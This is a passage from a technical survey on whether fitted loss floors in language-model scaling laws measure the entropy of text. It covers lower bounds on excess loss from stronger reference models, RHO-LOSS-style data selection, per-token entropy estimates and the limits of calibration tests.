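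Li and colleagues refitted the reconstructed Chinchilla data, starting the optimizer from the coefficients that Hoffmann and colleagues had published, and got nearly the same curve. A search from 4,500 starting points found a better fit. Someone who checks a published floor by starting from the published values may therefore wrongly confirm it.

### What a reported floor should come with

Of the 51 papers in Li and colleagues' survey, 28 described how they fitted their curves, 19 provided analysis code, and 17 provided losses or model checkpoints. Without the losses, other researchers have to reconstruct them from figures, as Besiroglu and colleagues did. A reader needs the following to judge a floor:

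- the equation, including whether it has a term for training data and how the authors counted parameters
- the size, number of training tokens, learning-rate schedule and held-out loss of every run, including any runs left out of the fit and the reason for leaving them out
- the evaluation text and the units, preferably nats or bits per byte
- the fitting loss, weights, optimizer and starting points, with evidence that different starting points lead to the same answer
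- a profile showing the error of the fit at each candidate floor, with the exponents refitted each time
- the floors obtained after leaving out the smallest models, the largest models and each family in turn
- a prediction for a model much larger than those in the fit, compared with its measured loss
- the lowest loss that any model has achieved on the same text
- the excess loss at both ends of the range, as well as at the best estimate

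## When a fitted floor can be read as entropy

A loss curve that levels off at $E$ shows where one kind of model, trained in one particular way, seems to be heading. Calling $E$ the entropy of the source is a further claim. Every predictor's expected loss is the entropy plus a KL divergence, so if the extrapolation is correct,

$$
E = H(Y\mid X) + R, \qquad R = \lim\, \mathbb{E}_X\,\mathrm{KL}(p_X\|q_X),
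$$

where the limit follows the predictor $q$ as its size and training data grow. The remainder $R$ is never negative. If it is zero, $E$ is the entropy and the rest of a model's loss is KL divergence. If it is positive, $E$ is only an upper bound on the entropy, and subtracting $E$ from a model's loss understates the excess by $R$.

Reading a fitted $E$ as the entropy takes five assumptions:

1. Large enough models of this kind can represent the source. Suppose the earlier coins, half with a 0.9 chance of heads and half with 0.1, each carry a mark that shows their type. If no model in the family can use the mark, the loss levels off at 0.693 nats, although the irreducible loss is 0.325.
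2. Training finds the best of these models, or comes arbitrarily close.
3. The fitted power law continues beyond the largest model.
4. Model size and training data both grow without limit.
5. The training and test data come from the same distribution. Otherwise even a perfect model of the training data has a positive KL divergence on the test data.

If the power law does not continue, $E$ can be too high or too low, in addition to the numerical uncertainty of the fit. If any of the other assumptions fails, $E$ is too high.

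### Kaplan's collision point

The idea that scaling curves might reveal the entropy of text goes back to a contradiction in Kaplan and colleagues' *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Their formulas have no floor. One predicts the loss from the training compute $C$, if the developer spends it efficiently, and another predicts it from the number of training tokens $D$:

$$
L(C) = \left(\frac{3.1\times10^8}{C}\right)^{0.050}, \qquad L(D) = \left(\frac{5.4\times10^{13}}{D}\right)^{0.095}.
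$$

Compute $C$ is measured in petaflop-days, where one petaflop-day is the work of a machine that performs $10^{15}$ operations per second for a day. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that efficient training uses each token once and needs only about $4\times10^{10}\,C^{0.26}$ tokens. With so little data, the loss can fall only as $C^{-0.025}$ under the second formula, which depends on data, but the first, which depends on compute, predicts that it falls as $C^{-0.050}$. Beyond some budget, the first formula therefore predicts a lower loss than the second allows. They estimate that the two predictions cross at roughly $10^4$ petaflop-days, $10^{12}$ parameters, $10^{12}$ tokens and 1.7 nats per token.

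They wrote that the most obvious interpretation was that the formulas break down at or before this point. They also conjectured that a model at the crossing might have extracted all the reliable information in text, in which case 1.7 nats would be a rough estimate of the entropy per token. But they cautioned that the numbers were highly uncertain and could vary by an order of magnitude either way, depending on the exact exponents.

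The published constants support this. Solving for the crossing with the rounded values above gives about $10^5$ petaflop-days and 1.49 nats per token. The paper's joint fit to model size and data has a data exponent of 0.103 and a constant of $1.8\times10^{13}$, which move the crossing to about $3\times10^6$ petaflop-days and 1.26 nats per token. At the paper's 4.3 characters per token, the estimates range from 0.29 to 0.40 nats per character.

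The crossing also depends on how slowly the data grow. Hoffmann and colleagues later concluded that training data should grow in proportion to model size, which means roughly like $C^{0.5}$. The data formula then falls like $C^{-0.048}$, almost as fast as the compute formula, and the crossing moves far out of range or disappears.

Low-resolution images give another reason for doubt. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) found the same contradiction for these images, even after subtracting a fitted floor from each curve. The curves therefore cross while the loss is still above the floor, so the loss at the crossing and the floor cannot both equal the images' entropy. Henighan and colleagues suggest that small models learn inefficiently from a single pass over the data and that larger models learn more efficiently. The compute curve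 would then look steep only while efficiency is still improving with model size, and would later bend to follow the data curve. This could happen even if the models' loss were not near the entropy.

### Reducible loss as KL divergence

The usual interpretation of the floor comes from the same paper by Henighan and colleagues. They trained transformers on images, video, captioned pictures and mathematics problems, and found that a constant plus a power law fitted the losses well. They interpreted the constant as the entropy of the data and the power-law term as the KL divergence between the data and the model. This interpretation assumes that a transformer could model the data exactly if it had unlimited data first, and then unlimited size and compute.

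They did not apply this interpretation to text. The language curves in their summary have no constant term, and they wrote that they could not yet meaningfully estimate the entropy, even with the largest language models.

Henighan and colleagues' boldest claim is that models with a billion parameters are nearly perfect on web photographs shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels. The roughly 100 million photographs come from a collection called YFCC100M, and the model predicts each picture's 192 colour values one at a time. The table gives the floors from the compute fits and the excess that the size curves imply for a model with a billion parameters.

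| Resolution | Fitted floor (nats per image) | Excess at a billion parameters (nats per image) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 by 8 | 602 | 3.8 |
| 16 by 16 | 2,026 | 28 |
| 32 by 32 | 6,806 | 356 |

An excess of 3.8 nats is less than 1 per cent of the loss and only 0.02 nats per colour value. Over a whole image, though, it means the model gives a typical picture about one forty-fifth of its true probability. The estimate also depends on which fit is used. A fit to dataset size put the floor at 599 nats instead of 602. Henighan and colleagues reasonably counted this as close agreement, but the 3-nat difference is nearly as large as the excess. The data support the claim that the reducible part is small, but not a particular value for it.

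All of this still assumes that $R$ is zero. If the images contained some regularity that none of the models had begun to learn, its contribution would be part of the 600 nats, not the 3.8.

A curve can fit well even if its floor is higher than the entropy. Henighan and colleagues warn that their largest models had not fully converged, so they trust the compute curves more. They also say that a constant plus a power law often fits well when every model trains for the same fixed number of steps, and the constant in such a fit can include loss that longer training would remove.

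Larger models also continued to learn useful things when their loss was close to the floor. When Henighan and colleagues retrained their 32-by-32 image models to classify pictures, accuracy kept improving smoothly with model size, even where the original loss curve had begun to flatten.

### Testing on a different distribution

Henighan and colleagues proposed using floors to measure how far apart two real collections of images are. They took models trained on YFCC100M and tested them on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. If an infinitely large model would reproduce the YFCC100M distribution exactly, its loss on ImageNet would level off at

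$$
H(\text{ImageNet}) + \mathrm{KL}(\text{ImageNet}\,\|\,\text{YFCC100M}).
$$

The measured losses followed a constant plus a power law. To isolate the divergence, the researchers also needed the entropy of ImageNet, which they would have estimated from the floor of models trained on ImageNet itself. Overfitting prevented this, so they reported no value for the divergence. They suggested that studying how the loss depends on dataset size might supply the entropy.

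Henighan and colleagues' mathematics experiments show that a fitted floor can be misleading when the training and test distributions differ. A program generated problems in algebra, arithmetic and other areas, and the loss counted only the characters of the answers. Each question determines its answer, so the entropy of the answers given the questions is zero. Yet on test problems harder than those in training, the fitted floor was 0.28 nats per character when loss was fitted against model size and 0.14 when it was fitted against compute. The researchers expected some loss to remain on the harder problems even if the training loss went to zero. Someone who did not know how the problems were made could have mistaken either number for randomness in the answers.

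### A floor where perfect reconstruction is possible

A fit to the loss of sparse autoencoders can need a floor even though the best possible loss is zero. A sparse autoencoder represents another network's internal activations with a few active units from a large pool, then reconstructs the activations from those units. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained them on activations from GPT-2 small and from models of the GPT-4 family, with pools of up to 16 million units. Their loss is the squared error of the reconstruction, divided by the error of always guessing the average activation.

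Gao and colleagues were unsure at first whether there should be a floor, but including one improved the fits substantially. In their formula for GPT-4, the floor with $k$ active units is $e^{-1.32}k^{-0.085}$, or 0.20 for 32 units. The formula gives a total error of 0.30 for a pool of 16 million units, so two thirds of the error appears irreducible. But they point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder could reconstruct every input perfectly with a single active unit, because its pool could contain a unit for every possible input.

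They suggest that the activations contain unstructured noise, which the units capture extremely slowly as the pool grows. If part of the error falls like $n^{-0.01}$, where $n$ is the number of units, a pool a thousand times larger would reduce that part by only 7 per cent, so it would look constant over any practical range.

Squared error does not split into entropy and KL divergence the way log loss does, and the perfect autoencoder is a useless lookup table. The autoencoder case is therefore weak evidence about how large $R$ is for language models, but it does show that researchers can need a constant to fit their curves even when the limit is zero.

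### Different training recipes, different floors

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, tried to find the lowest loss achievable with 200 million tokens of web text and unlimited compute. With ordinary settings, larger models eventually overfitted and did worse. After they raised weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, to as much as 30 times its usual strength, loss fell steadily as model size increased over four sizes from 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The fitted curve was $3.43 + 0.05/N^{1.02}$, with $N$ in billions of parameters.

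They then trained several 300-million-parameter models on the same tokens and averaged their outputs. The ensemble's loss also followed a power law, this time in the number of models.

| Recipe | What grows without limit | Fitted floor (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
| One model with strong weight decay | Model size | 3.43 |
| Ensemble with the same settings | Number of models | 3.34 |
| Ensemble with settings tuned for many models | Number of models | 3.27 |

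All three floors are estimates for the same tokens and test text, so at most one can be the lowest loss achievable with those tokens. When Kim and colleagues varied the random seed, the estimated floors changed by at most 0.02, far less than the gaps in the table. The conclusion is supported by measurement as well as extrapolation, since an ensemble of three models already had a measured loss below 3.43.

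A single model of 300 million parameters, trained to imitate an ensemble of eight models, also had a loss below 3.43. So even a fairly small network can represent a better predictor than the supposed limit for infinitely large ones. The loss stayed at 3.43 because of how the models learned from the data, not because they lacked capacity.

Kim and colleagues use these floors to compare recipes and do not present them as the entropy of text. Their dataset is fixed, and Kaplan and colleagues had already noted that no model trained on a fixed, finite amount of data should be expected to approach the entropy. Besiroglu and colleagues' refit of the Chinchilla curve suggests how large this effect is. At 200 million tokens, its data term is 1.9 nats, so even an infinitely large model would level off at about 3.7 nats per token, about twice the fitted floor of 1.82.

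The experiment doesn't show whether recipes would still have different floors if the data grew as well. Kim and colleagues estimate that their best recipe, which combines larger models with larger ensembles, needs 5.17 times less data than the ordinary one, and they predict that this advantage persists with more tokens. If one recipe always needed a fixed fraction of the other's data, both would approach the same limit, and their Chinchilla curves would differ in $B$ but not in $E$. In fits where only model size varies, though, a poor recipe raises the floor, as limited data does.

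### Theories in which the floor is the entropy

There are sources for which the usual reading is provably correct. Jeon and Van Roy's 2024 paper considers labels of 0 or 1 generated by a neural network with an infinitely wide hidden layer. The network outputs a probability, so the labels have a positive entropy. A learner with only $n$ hidden units observes $T$ labelled examples. Its average excess loss over those examples is at most

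$$
\frac{dK\ln\left(1+\frac nK\right)\left[\ln(36\,e\,TK)+\frac2d\ln(2n)\right]}{2T} + \frac{3K}{n},
$$

where $d$ is the number of inputs and $K$ controls the complexity of the source. The first term is the cost of learning from limited data, and the second is the cost of limited width. With $d = 10$ and $K = 100$, the bound takes these values:

| Hidden units | Examples | Upper bound on the excess (nats) |
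|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 million | 0.088 |
| 10,000 | 1 billion | 0.030 |
| 1 million | 1 million | 0.120 |
| 1 million | 1 billion | 0.0005 |

More data alone cannot bring the bound below 0.03 for the smaller network, and more width alone makes the bound worse. If both grow suitably, the bound goes to zero and the loss converges to the conditional entropy. The proof assumes that the learner performs exact Bayesian inference and knows what type of network produced the labels, neither of which holds in real training.

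A theorem in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws* (Jeon and Van Roy, 2022) shows where the difference would appear. The theorem applies to a learner that updates its parameters one example at a time, as gradient descent does, and assumes that training converges to a result that does not depend on which examples it used. The loss then has four parts: the entropy, an error from the limits of what the algorithm can learn, an error from finite data, and an inferential error. The inferential error is the extra loss from using the network's raw output instead of the best prediction someone could infer from its parameters. Jeon and Van Roy set it to zero because they lacked the theoretical tools to study it. If it does not vanish in real networks, it is part of $R$.

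More recent theories assume that the floor is the entropy. *Effective Frontiers* (Zou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) derives power laws for the reducible loss alone. It models learning as the mastery of separate patterns, where the $k$-th most common pattern has a frequency proportional to $k^{-\alpha}$. The reducible loss then falls with the amount of data $D$ as $D^{-(\alpha-1)/\alpha}$. For $\alpha = 1.01$, the exponent is about 0.01, the same as in the noise example for autoencoders. The loss from a long tail of rare patterns can therefore fall so slowly that an analyst could mistake it for part of the floor, even when the true floor is exactly the entropy.

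*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) also treats the conditional entropy as the floor. Its formula adds only the larger of the size term and the data term to this floor, while the Chinchilla curve adds both. If a model has a loss of 2.0 nats and each term is 0.1, the floor is 1.9 nats by Majumdar's formula and 1.8 by the Chinchilla curve. Theorists and curve-fitters can therefore agree that the floor is the entropy but disagree about its value.

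These theories show that a constant fitted to real losses could be the entropy, and they specify conditions under which it is. They do not test whether text and current training methods meet those conditions, which is an empirical question.

### Agreement between unrelated model families

If two quite different kinds of model levelled off at the same loss on the same text, the floor would be less likely to reflect a weakness of either. The support is limited, however, because the entropy cancels when we compare their floors:

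$$
E_1 - E_2 = \bigl(H + R_1\bigr) - \bigl(H + R_2\bigr) = R_1 - R_2.
$$

If two model families have equal floors, they also have equal remainders. When the families have little in common, the simplest explanation is that both remainders are zero, since different weaknesses would rarely raise the loss by exactly the same amount. But two families can share a weakness, either because they trained on the same limited data with similar versions of gradient descent or because they missed the same regularities, which no feasible predictor could compute. Researchers who fit the same formula to both families over the same range of sizes may also make the same extrapolation error.

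Testing a second family of models can expose a weakness in the first. Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network that processes text through a running summary, on the same data with the same context length. The LSTMs did as well as the transformers on tokens early in the context but worse on later ones. Someone who had studied only LSTMs might have attributed the extra loss on later tokens to the entropy of the text. The match on early tokens is weaker evidence about the entropy there, because both families could have been equally far from it.

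Agreement between model families also counts only if each family's floor is fitted separately. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues required their five model families to share one floor, so the common value is an assumption of the fit rather than a finding.

Disagreement between fitted floors is easier to interpret than agreement. If two model families level off at 1.80 and 1.70 nats on the same text and both extrapolations are correct, at least 0.10 nats of the higher floor is reducible. The lower floor could still be well above the entropy.

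## Comparing with a stronger reference model

The entropy of a text cancels when we subtract one model's loss from another's on that text. Let $q$ be the model under test, $r$ a reference model and $p$ the true distribution. Both expected losses contain the same $H(Y\mid X)$, so

$$
L(q) - L(r) = \mathbb{E}_X\,\mathrm{KL}(p_X\|q_X) - \mathbb{E}_X\,\mathrm{KL}(p_X\|r_X) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_X\,\mathrm{KL}(p_X\|q_X).
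$$

The right-hand side is the excess loss of $q$, so the gap is a lower bound on that excess. Computing the gap doesn't require knowing the entropy or fitting a curve. The bound is too low by the reference's own excess loss, so it is exact only when the reference is perfect.

On the August 2026 sample of web pages, Qwen2.5-72B has a loss of 0.3952 nats per byte and DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base has a loss of 0.3337. At least 0.0615 nats per byte, or 16 per cent of Qwen's loss, is therefore excess. A weaker reference model would give a smaller lower bound on the excess.

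| Reference | Loss of the reference (nats per byte) | Lower bound on Qwen2.5-72B's excess |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air-Base | 0.3848 | 0.0104 |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 0.3656 | 0.0297 |
| GLM-4.5-Base | 0.3527 | 0.0425 |
| Kimi-K2-Base | 0.3402 | 0.0550 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base | 0.3337 | 0.0615 |

Someone who had only GLM-4.5-Air-Base for comparison might have concluded that Qwen was close to optimal. The method gives no information about how far the best model in a comparison is from optimal, because the largest lower bound it can put on that gap is zero.

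The entropies cancel only if both models have the same context. A reference with a longer context has a lower irreducible loss, so part of its advantage comes from extra information rather than better prediction. The ranking of references can also change with context length. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues limited models to 512 bytes of context for their character-level study, Kimi-K2-Base had a loss of 0.638 bits per byte and DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base had 0.682, the reverse of their order in the table.

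### Why the difference is more precise than the losses

A page full of unusual names is hard for both models, so the difference between their losses varies less across documents than either loss does. If each loss has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ across documents and the two have a correlation of $\rho$, the difference has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$. If $\sigma$ is 0.12 nats per byte, as assumed earlier, and $\rho$ is 0.95, the 95 per cent margin on the mean difference over 96 documents is ±0.008 nats per byte. With a separate sample of 96 documents for each model, the margin would be ±0.034.

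To get the smaller margin, the analyst has to resample documents, keeping each document's two losses together. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues resample the 96 texts this way to compare the calibration of Qwen models, but they give no intervals for differences in loss.

Both models should also score the same bytes. If one tokenizer cuts off the last 1 per cent of the text, and that part has a loss 0.1 nats below the average, the model's measured loss rises by 0.001. That is small compared with Qwen's 0.0615, but it is about a sixth of the 0.0065 that separates Kimi from DeepSeek.

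### Treating the reference as the truth

Average differences don't show where a model predicts poorly, and the difference at a single position depends heavily on which token comes next. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues therefore measure $\mathrm{KL}(r_X\|q_X)$ at each position. This divergence depends only on the two models' predictions, and it would equal the excess of $q$ if the next token followed the reference's distribution.

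The model's divergence from the reference does not bound its excess loss. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.7, the model predicts 0.6 and the reference predicts 0.78. The reference is slightly better, so the difference in expected loss gives a valid lower bound of 0.0043 nats on the model's excess loss, which is actually 0.0216. The divergence from the reference is 0.073, more than three times the true excess, because the reference errs in the opposite direction and the divergence counts that error as the model's.

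The choice of reference therefore matters a lot. For Qwen models of up to 14 billion parameters, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B, whose own excess is at least 0.0615 nats per byte. For the DataDecide models they used OLMo-7B and left out the largest DataDecide size, because a reference is less reliable when the tested models are close to it in quality. They chose another reference, MPT-30B, by its loss on 16 of the texts and excluded those texts from the later scoring.

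### RHO-LOSS

Researchers have also subtracted a reference model's loss on individual training examples to decide which ones are worth training on. A model can have a high loss on an example because it has not learned it yet, or because the label is wrong or ambiguous. *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable* (Mindermann, Brauner et al., 2022) introduced reducible holdout loss selection (RHO-LOSS) to tell these cases apart.

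Their ideal rule is to pick the example $(x,y)$ that would most reduce the loss on a held-out set $D_{\text{ho}}$. Trying every candidate would be far too expensive, but Bayes' rule gives a shortcut. If $D$ is the data used so far and $L[y\mid x;D]$ is the loss on $y$ after training on $D$, then

$$
\log\frac{p(y_{\text{ho}}\mid x_{\text{ho}};\,D,(x,y))}{p(y_{\text{ho}}\mid x_{\text{ho}};\,D)} = L[y\mid x;\,D] - L[y\mid x;\,D, D_{\text{ho}}].
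$$

The left-hand side is the drop in held-out loss from training on the example, and the right-hand side is the drop in the example's loss from training on the held-out set. Because the two are equal, a model trained on the held-out set can score every candidate without training on each candidate separately.

In practice, Mindermann and colleagues use a cheaper version:

1. Train a small model on the held-out set alone.
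2. Record its loss on every training example. They call this the irreducible holdout loss.
3. At each step, draw a large random batch and subtract the recorded losses from the main model's current losses.
4. Train on the tenth of the batch with the largest differences.

An example the model has already learned has a low current loss, and a mislabelled one has a high recorded loss, so both get low scores.

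On Clothing-1M, over a million clothing photographs with unreliable labels from the web, RHO-LOSS needed on average 18 times fewer training steps than random selection across several network designs. With ResNet-50, final accuracy rose from 70 to 72 per cent. Gains on cleaner data were usually smaller. On CIFAR-10, RHO-LOSS took 39 passes over the data to reach 80 per cent accuracy, while random selection took 79.

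Counting only training steps overstates the savings, because it leaves out the computation used to choose examples. Scoring ten candidates for every example used takes about 3.3 times as much computation as the training step. *No Train No Gain* (2023) also lists the computation needed to train the small model and run it over the whole training set. On Clothing-1M, Mindermann and colleagues report that total computation, including the small model's training, still fell by a factor of 2.7.

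The recorded loss is a poor estimate of the irreducible loss. The small model for Clothing-1M was only 62 per cent accurate, well below the model it helped to train. Mindermann and colleagues point out that the "reducible" loss can therefore be negative. *Prioritizing Samples in Reinforcement Learning with Reducible Loss* (2022) states that the estimate becomes more accurate with more held-out data, but a small network only approaches the lowest loss it can reach itself.

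Data selection still works despite this because it needs only a rough ranking. In a test on handwritten digits, scores from the version that needs less compute had a rank correlation of 0.51 with scores from the closest feasible version of the ideal rule. On CIFAR-10, a reference model with 21 times fewer parameters than the main model sped up training at least as much as a full-sized one.

### From examples to tokens and domains

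*Irreducible Curriculum for Language Model Pretraining* (2023) extended RHO-LOSS to language models, again with a small reference. *DoReMi* (2023) works on whole domains, such as web pages or books, and gives more weight to those where a model's loss is furthest above the reference's. An earlier method, DRO-LM, used a reference that predicts each word from the previous one. *DoReMi* instead uses a reference of the same size and design as the model, to keep the two losses on a similar scale. Such a reference can show what the model has not learned yet, but it gives little indication of what a better design could learn.

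In *Rho-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) score individual tokens by the gap between a model's loss and a reference model's. They trained the reference on 500 million tokens of high-quality mathematics, then continued training a 1.1-billion-parameter model on mathematical web pages, using only the 60 per cent of tokens with the largest gap. Its average accuracy on mathematics tests was 38.1 per cent, compared with 21.6 per cent after training on all tokens. *ssToken* (2025), which selects tokens for fine-tuning, defines the gap in the same way but argues for methods that are more practical and flexible than those that rely on a reference model.

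Lin and colleagues call the gap between the model's loss and the reference's loss "excess loss", but it leaves out the reference's own excess over the irreducible loss and depends on the reference's training data. A reference trained on curated mathematics will have a high loss on an advertisement in the middle of a web page, even if a model trained on many advertisements could predict it easily. The gap on the advertisement's tokens is then small because they are off-topic, whether or not they are random.

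They also tracked the losses of about 320,000 validation tokens during ordinary training. The loss fell for 26 per cent of the tokens, stayed low for 51 per cent, rose for 12 per cent and stayed high for 11 per cent. They suggest that the last group is probably inherently unpredictable. But these losses came from one small model trained on 15 billion tokens, and a larger model might learn to predict some of the tokens in that group.

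### Surprisal and entropy

The surprisal of an outcome is minus the logarithm of its probability, and entropy is the average surprisal over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A reference model's loss on one example estimates the surprisal of that example's outcome rather than the entropy, even when the reference is perfect.

The difference is largest for rare events. Suppose a machine fails on one day in a thousand, and a perfect predictor assigns a 0.001 probability of failure each day.

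| What happens | Probability | Surprisal (nats) | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 0.001 | 6.908 | 0.0079 |
| No failure | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.0079 |

On a day with a failure, the perfect predictor's loss is 6.908 nats, nearly 900 times the entropy of 0.0079 nats. On any other day it is an eighth of the entropy. Estimating the entropy to within 10 per cent by averaging losses would take about 290,000 independent days. We also can't tell from one high loss whether the entropy is low, as it is for this machine, or high, as it is for a draw among a thousand equally likely names, where the loss and the entropy are both 6.908 nats.

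Surprisal is not a lower bound on the loss for a single example either. A predictor that always gave failure a probability of 0.5 would have a loss of 0.693 nats on the day of the failure, but a higher loss than necessary on all the other days. For the same reason, a high score on selected examples does not show that a model is imperfect. Suppose a model correctly gives a coin a 0.7 chance of heads, and a worse reference gives 0.9. The model's loss exceeds the reference's by 0.251 nats on every head, so an analyst who kept only the positive differences would find an excess of 0.251 nats in a perfect predictor. Over all flips, the average difference is −0.154 nats. The bound holds only for averages over examples that the analyst chose without looking at their outcomes.

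The reference model's full set of predicted probabilities gives an entropy for each context, and some researchers train probes to predict a larger model's entropy from a smaller model's activations. However, the reference model's entropy equals the true entropy only if its predictions are right.

### Entropy estimates for individual tokens

Badger and Neligeorge (2025), in *Know Your Limits*, propose a network for estimating the entropy of each token. An encoder reads a whole passage, including the tokens that the network still has to predict, and compresses it into a short vector. A decoder then predicts the tokens in order, using the vector and the preceding tokens. Since the vector contains hints about the answers, its size must count towards the loss:

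$$
\text{total loss per token} = \frac{\text{bits in the vector}\times\ln 2}{\text{tokens in the passage}} + \text{average loss of the decoder}.
$$

Sending a vector of 64 numbers at 8 bits each adds 0.347 nats per token for a passage of 1,024 tokens. Adding this to the decoder's loss gives the length of a real code, because a sender could transmit the vector and then the tokens. On fresh text, the total is therefore an upper bound on the entropy, provided the decoder's loss is measured with the vector's numbers rounded to 8 bits. Badger and Neligeorge found that adding noise during training made this rounding almost harmless.

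The bound was still looser than the one from an ordinary language model. After 32.8 billion training tokens, the decoder's loss on full-length passages was 2.297 nats per token, for a total of 2.644. An ordinary language model trained on the same number of tokens had a loss of 2.549. Badger and Neligeorge predicted from the trend that their network would overtake it at around 46 billion tokens.

The value for one token is the decoder's summed loss for a passage that ends with the token, minus its summed loss for a passage that ends just before it. If the vectors for the two passages are the same size, their contributions cancel. One version of the method uses two networks with different passage lengths. Another, which takes less compute, runs a single network twice with the passage shifted by one token.

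They justify the subtraction with the chain rule for entropy, which applies to averages over all possible passages. For a single passage, the difference estimates the surprisal of the token that occurred.

One of their experiments supports this reading. They trained further networks to predict the per-token estimates. A network given the token explained 92 per cent of the variance, while one given only the preceding text explained 37 per cent. Badger and Neligeorge conclude that it is hard to predict which tokens are predictable. But the entropy of the next token depends only on the preceding text, so if the estimates were entropies, giving the network the token should add little.

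The subtraction also magnifies errors. The decoder's losses add up to about 2,350 nats over a full passage. If the network is 0.1 per cent less efficient on one passage than on the other, the estimate for the token moves by 2.35 nats, about the average loss per token. Both totals are upper bounds on average, but their difference is not a bound in either direction. The estimates explained only 33 per cent of the variance in an ordinary model's token losses, although the two models compressed text about equally well overall. Badger and Neligeorge also report that estimates for the first 100 or so tokens are poor, and that the method needs a separate run for every token.

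They also claim to prove that training a model below the entropy of its training data must raise its loss on other data. The proof assumes that the training and test losses sum to at least the combined entropy of the two sets. This holds for a predictor fixed before the data are drawn, but it need not hold for a trained model, which depends on its training set. For example, a predictor that stored every training passage and used the true probabilities for all others would have zero training loss and optimal test loss.

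Their training experiment is more persuasive as a practical result. They trained a model of about 75 million parameters for many passes over 50,000 documents, minimizing the distance between each token's loss and the estimate for that token instead of the loss itself.

| Training method, with early stopping | Held-out loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 3.515 |
| Ordinary loss and dropout | 3.440 |
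| Distance from the estimates | 3.364 |
| Distance from the estimates and dropout | 3.280 |

(Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting.) The gain does not show that the estimates are lower bounds on the loss. They come from another model that generalizes well, so they may help by passing on some of what that model learned. Even estimates that were consistently too high could stop the smaller model from memorizing.

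### References that have seen the examples

A leak in the reference's training data makes the bound invalid. If memorized documents lower the reference's measured loss by 0.019 nats per byte, the apparent excess of every model compared with it rises by the same amount. A leak in the tested model's training data does less harm, because it lowers that model's measured loss and makes the bound on its excess too small. Analysts should therefore check the reference's training data most carefully.

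The effect can reverse the score of a single example. A reference model that has memorized a wrong label has almost no loss on it, so the label looks worth learning for the main model. In the Clothing-1M experiment, the small model had trained on a tenth of the examples it later scored.

Cross-fitting solves this without a held-out set. The analyst splits the data in half, trains one reference on each half, and scores every example with the reference that did not train on it. Mindermann and colleagues did this on several image datasets and found speed-ups similar to those with a held-out set. Training the two references takes no more compute than training one on all the data. As with any held-out text, copies and passages from the same document have to stay in the same half.

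Cross-fitting weakens the reference because each model trains on only part of the data. According to Besiroglu and colleagues' refit of the Chinchilla curve, halving a training set of 100 billion tokens raises the loss by 0.057 nats per token. If the set is split into ten parts and each reference trains on nine of them, the loss rises by only 0.008, but the analyst has to train ten models. Cross-fitting is also impossible with a finished model such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, so using recent text remains the main protection against testing the model on text it was trained on.

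### Shared blind spots and the reference's own excess

Subtracting the two losses cancels any error that both models make, along with the entropy. If neither model can read the marks on the coins described earlier, both predict 0.5 and the difference in their losses is zero, although each has an excess of 0.368 nats. A larger model from the same family is especially likely to share such errors, because it usually has a similar design and training data. References from other families may expose some of these errors, and each gives a valid bound, so the analyst can use the largest bound. For data such as the output of a pseudorandom generator, no feasible reference would help.

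Even if the reference has no leaks or shared errors, the bound omits the reference's own excess loss. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' range for the irreducible loss puts the excess of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base between zero and 0.074 nats per byte. Adding this to the measured difference between the two models puts Qwen2.5-72B's excess between 0.061 and 0.135. The lower figure is the measured difference itself, but the upper one is only as reliable as the extrapolated estimate of the irreducible loss.

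## What calibration tests can and cannot show about excess loss

A stronger reference model can reveal excess loss in a weaker one, but the strongest model available has no such reference. Calibration tests need no second model, so they can be applied to any predictor. They check, for example, whether outcomes that a predictor gives a 70 per cent chance occur 70 per cent of the time. A predictor that fails must have excess loss, but one that passes may still fail to use most of the predictive information in its context.

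### Splitting the excess loss

Group together all the contexts in which a predictor outputs the same distribution $q_X$, and let $c_X$ be the distribution of outcomes in that group. The predictor is calibrated if $c_X = q_X$ in every group. The ratio $c_X/q_X$ is the same throughout a group, so averaging its logarithm over the true probabilities $p_X$ gives the same result as averaging it over $c_X$. Writing $\frac{p}{q}$ as $\frac{p}{c}\cdot\frac{c}{q}$ therefore splits the excess loss in two:

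$$
L(q) = \underbrace{H(Y\mid X)}_{\text{irreducible loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_X\,\mathrm{KL}(p_X\|c_X)}_{\text{grouping loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_X\,\mathrm{KL}(c_X\|q_X)}_{\text{calibration error}}.
$$

Grouping loss arises when a predictor gives the same probability to cases whose true probabilities differ. Half of the marked coins in the earlier example have a 0.9 chance of heads, and half have a 0.1 chance.

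| Prediction for the two types | Log loss (nats) | Irreducible loss | Grouping loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 | 0 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.714 | 0.325 | 0.368 | 0.020 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.470 | 0.325 | 0 | 0.145 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 | 0 |

The predictor that always gives 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, because half of all flips land heads. No test that uses only its predictions and the outcomes can detect its 0.368 nats of excess loss from ignoring the mark. The overconfident predictor in the third row is badly calibrated but has a much lower loss.

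Checking accuracy as well as calibration does not rule out excess loss. If a predictor gives 0.7 to every case in a group where half the cases have a true probability of 0.55 and half have 0.85, it is calibrated and has the lowest possible error rate, but its excess loss is 0.055 nats.

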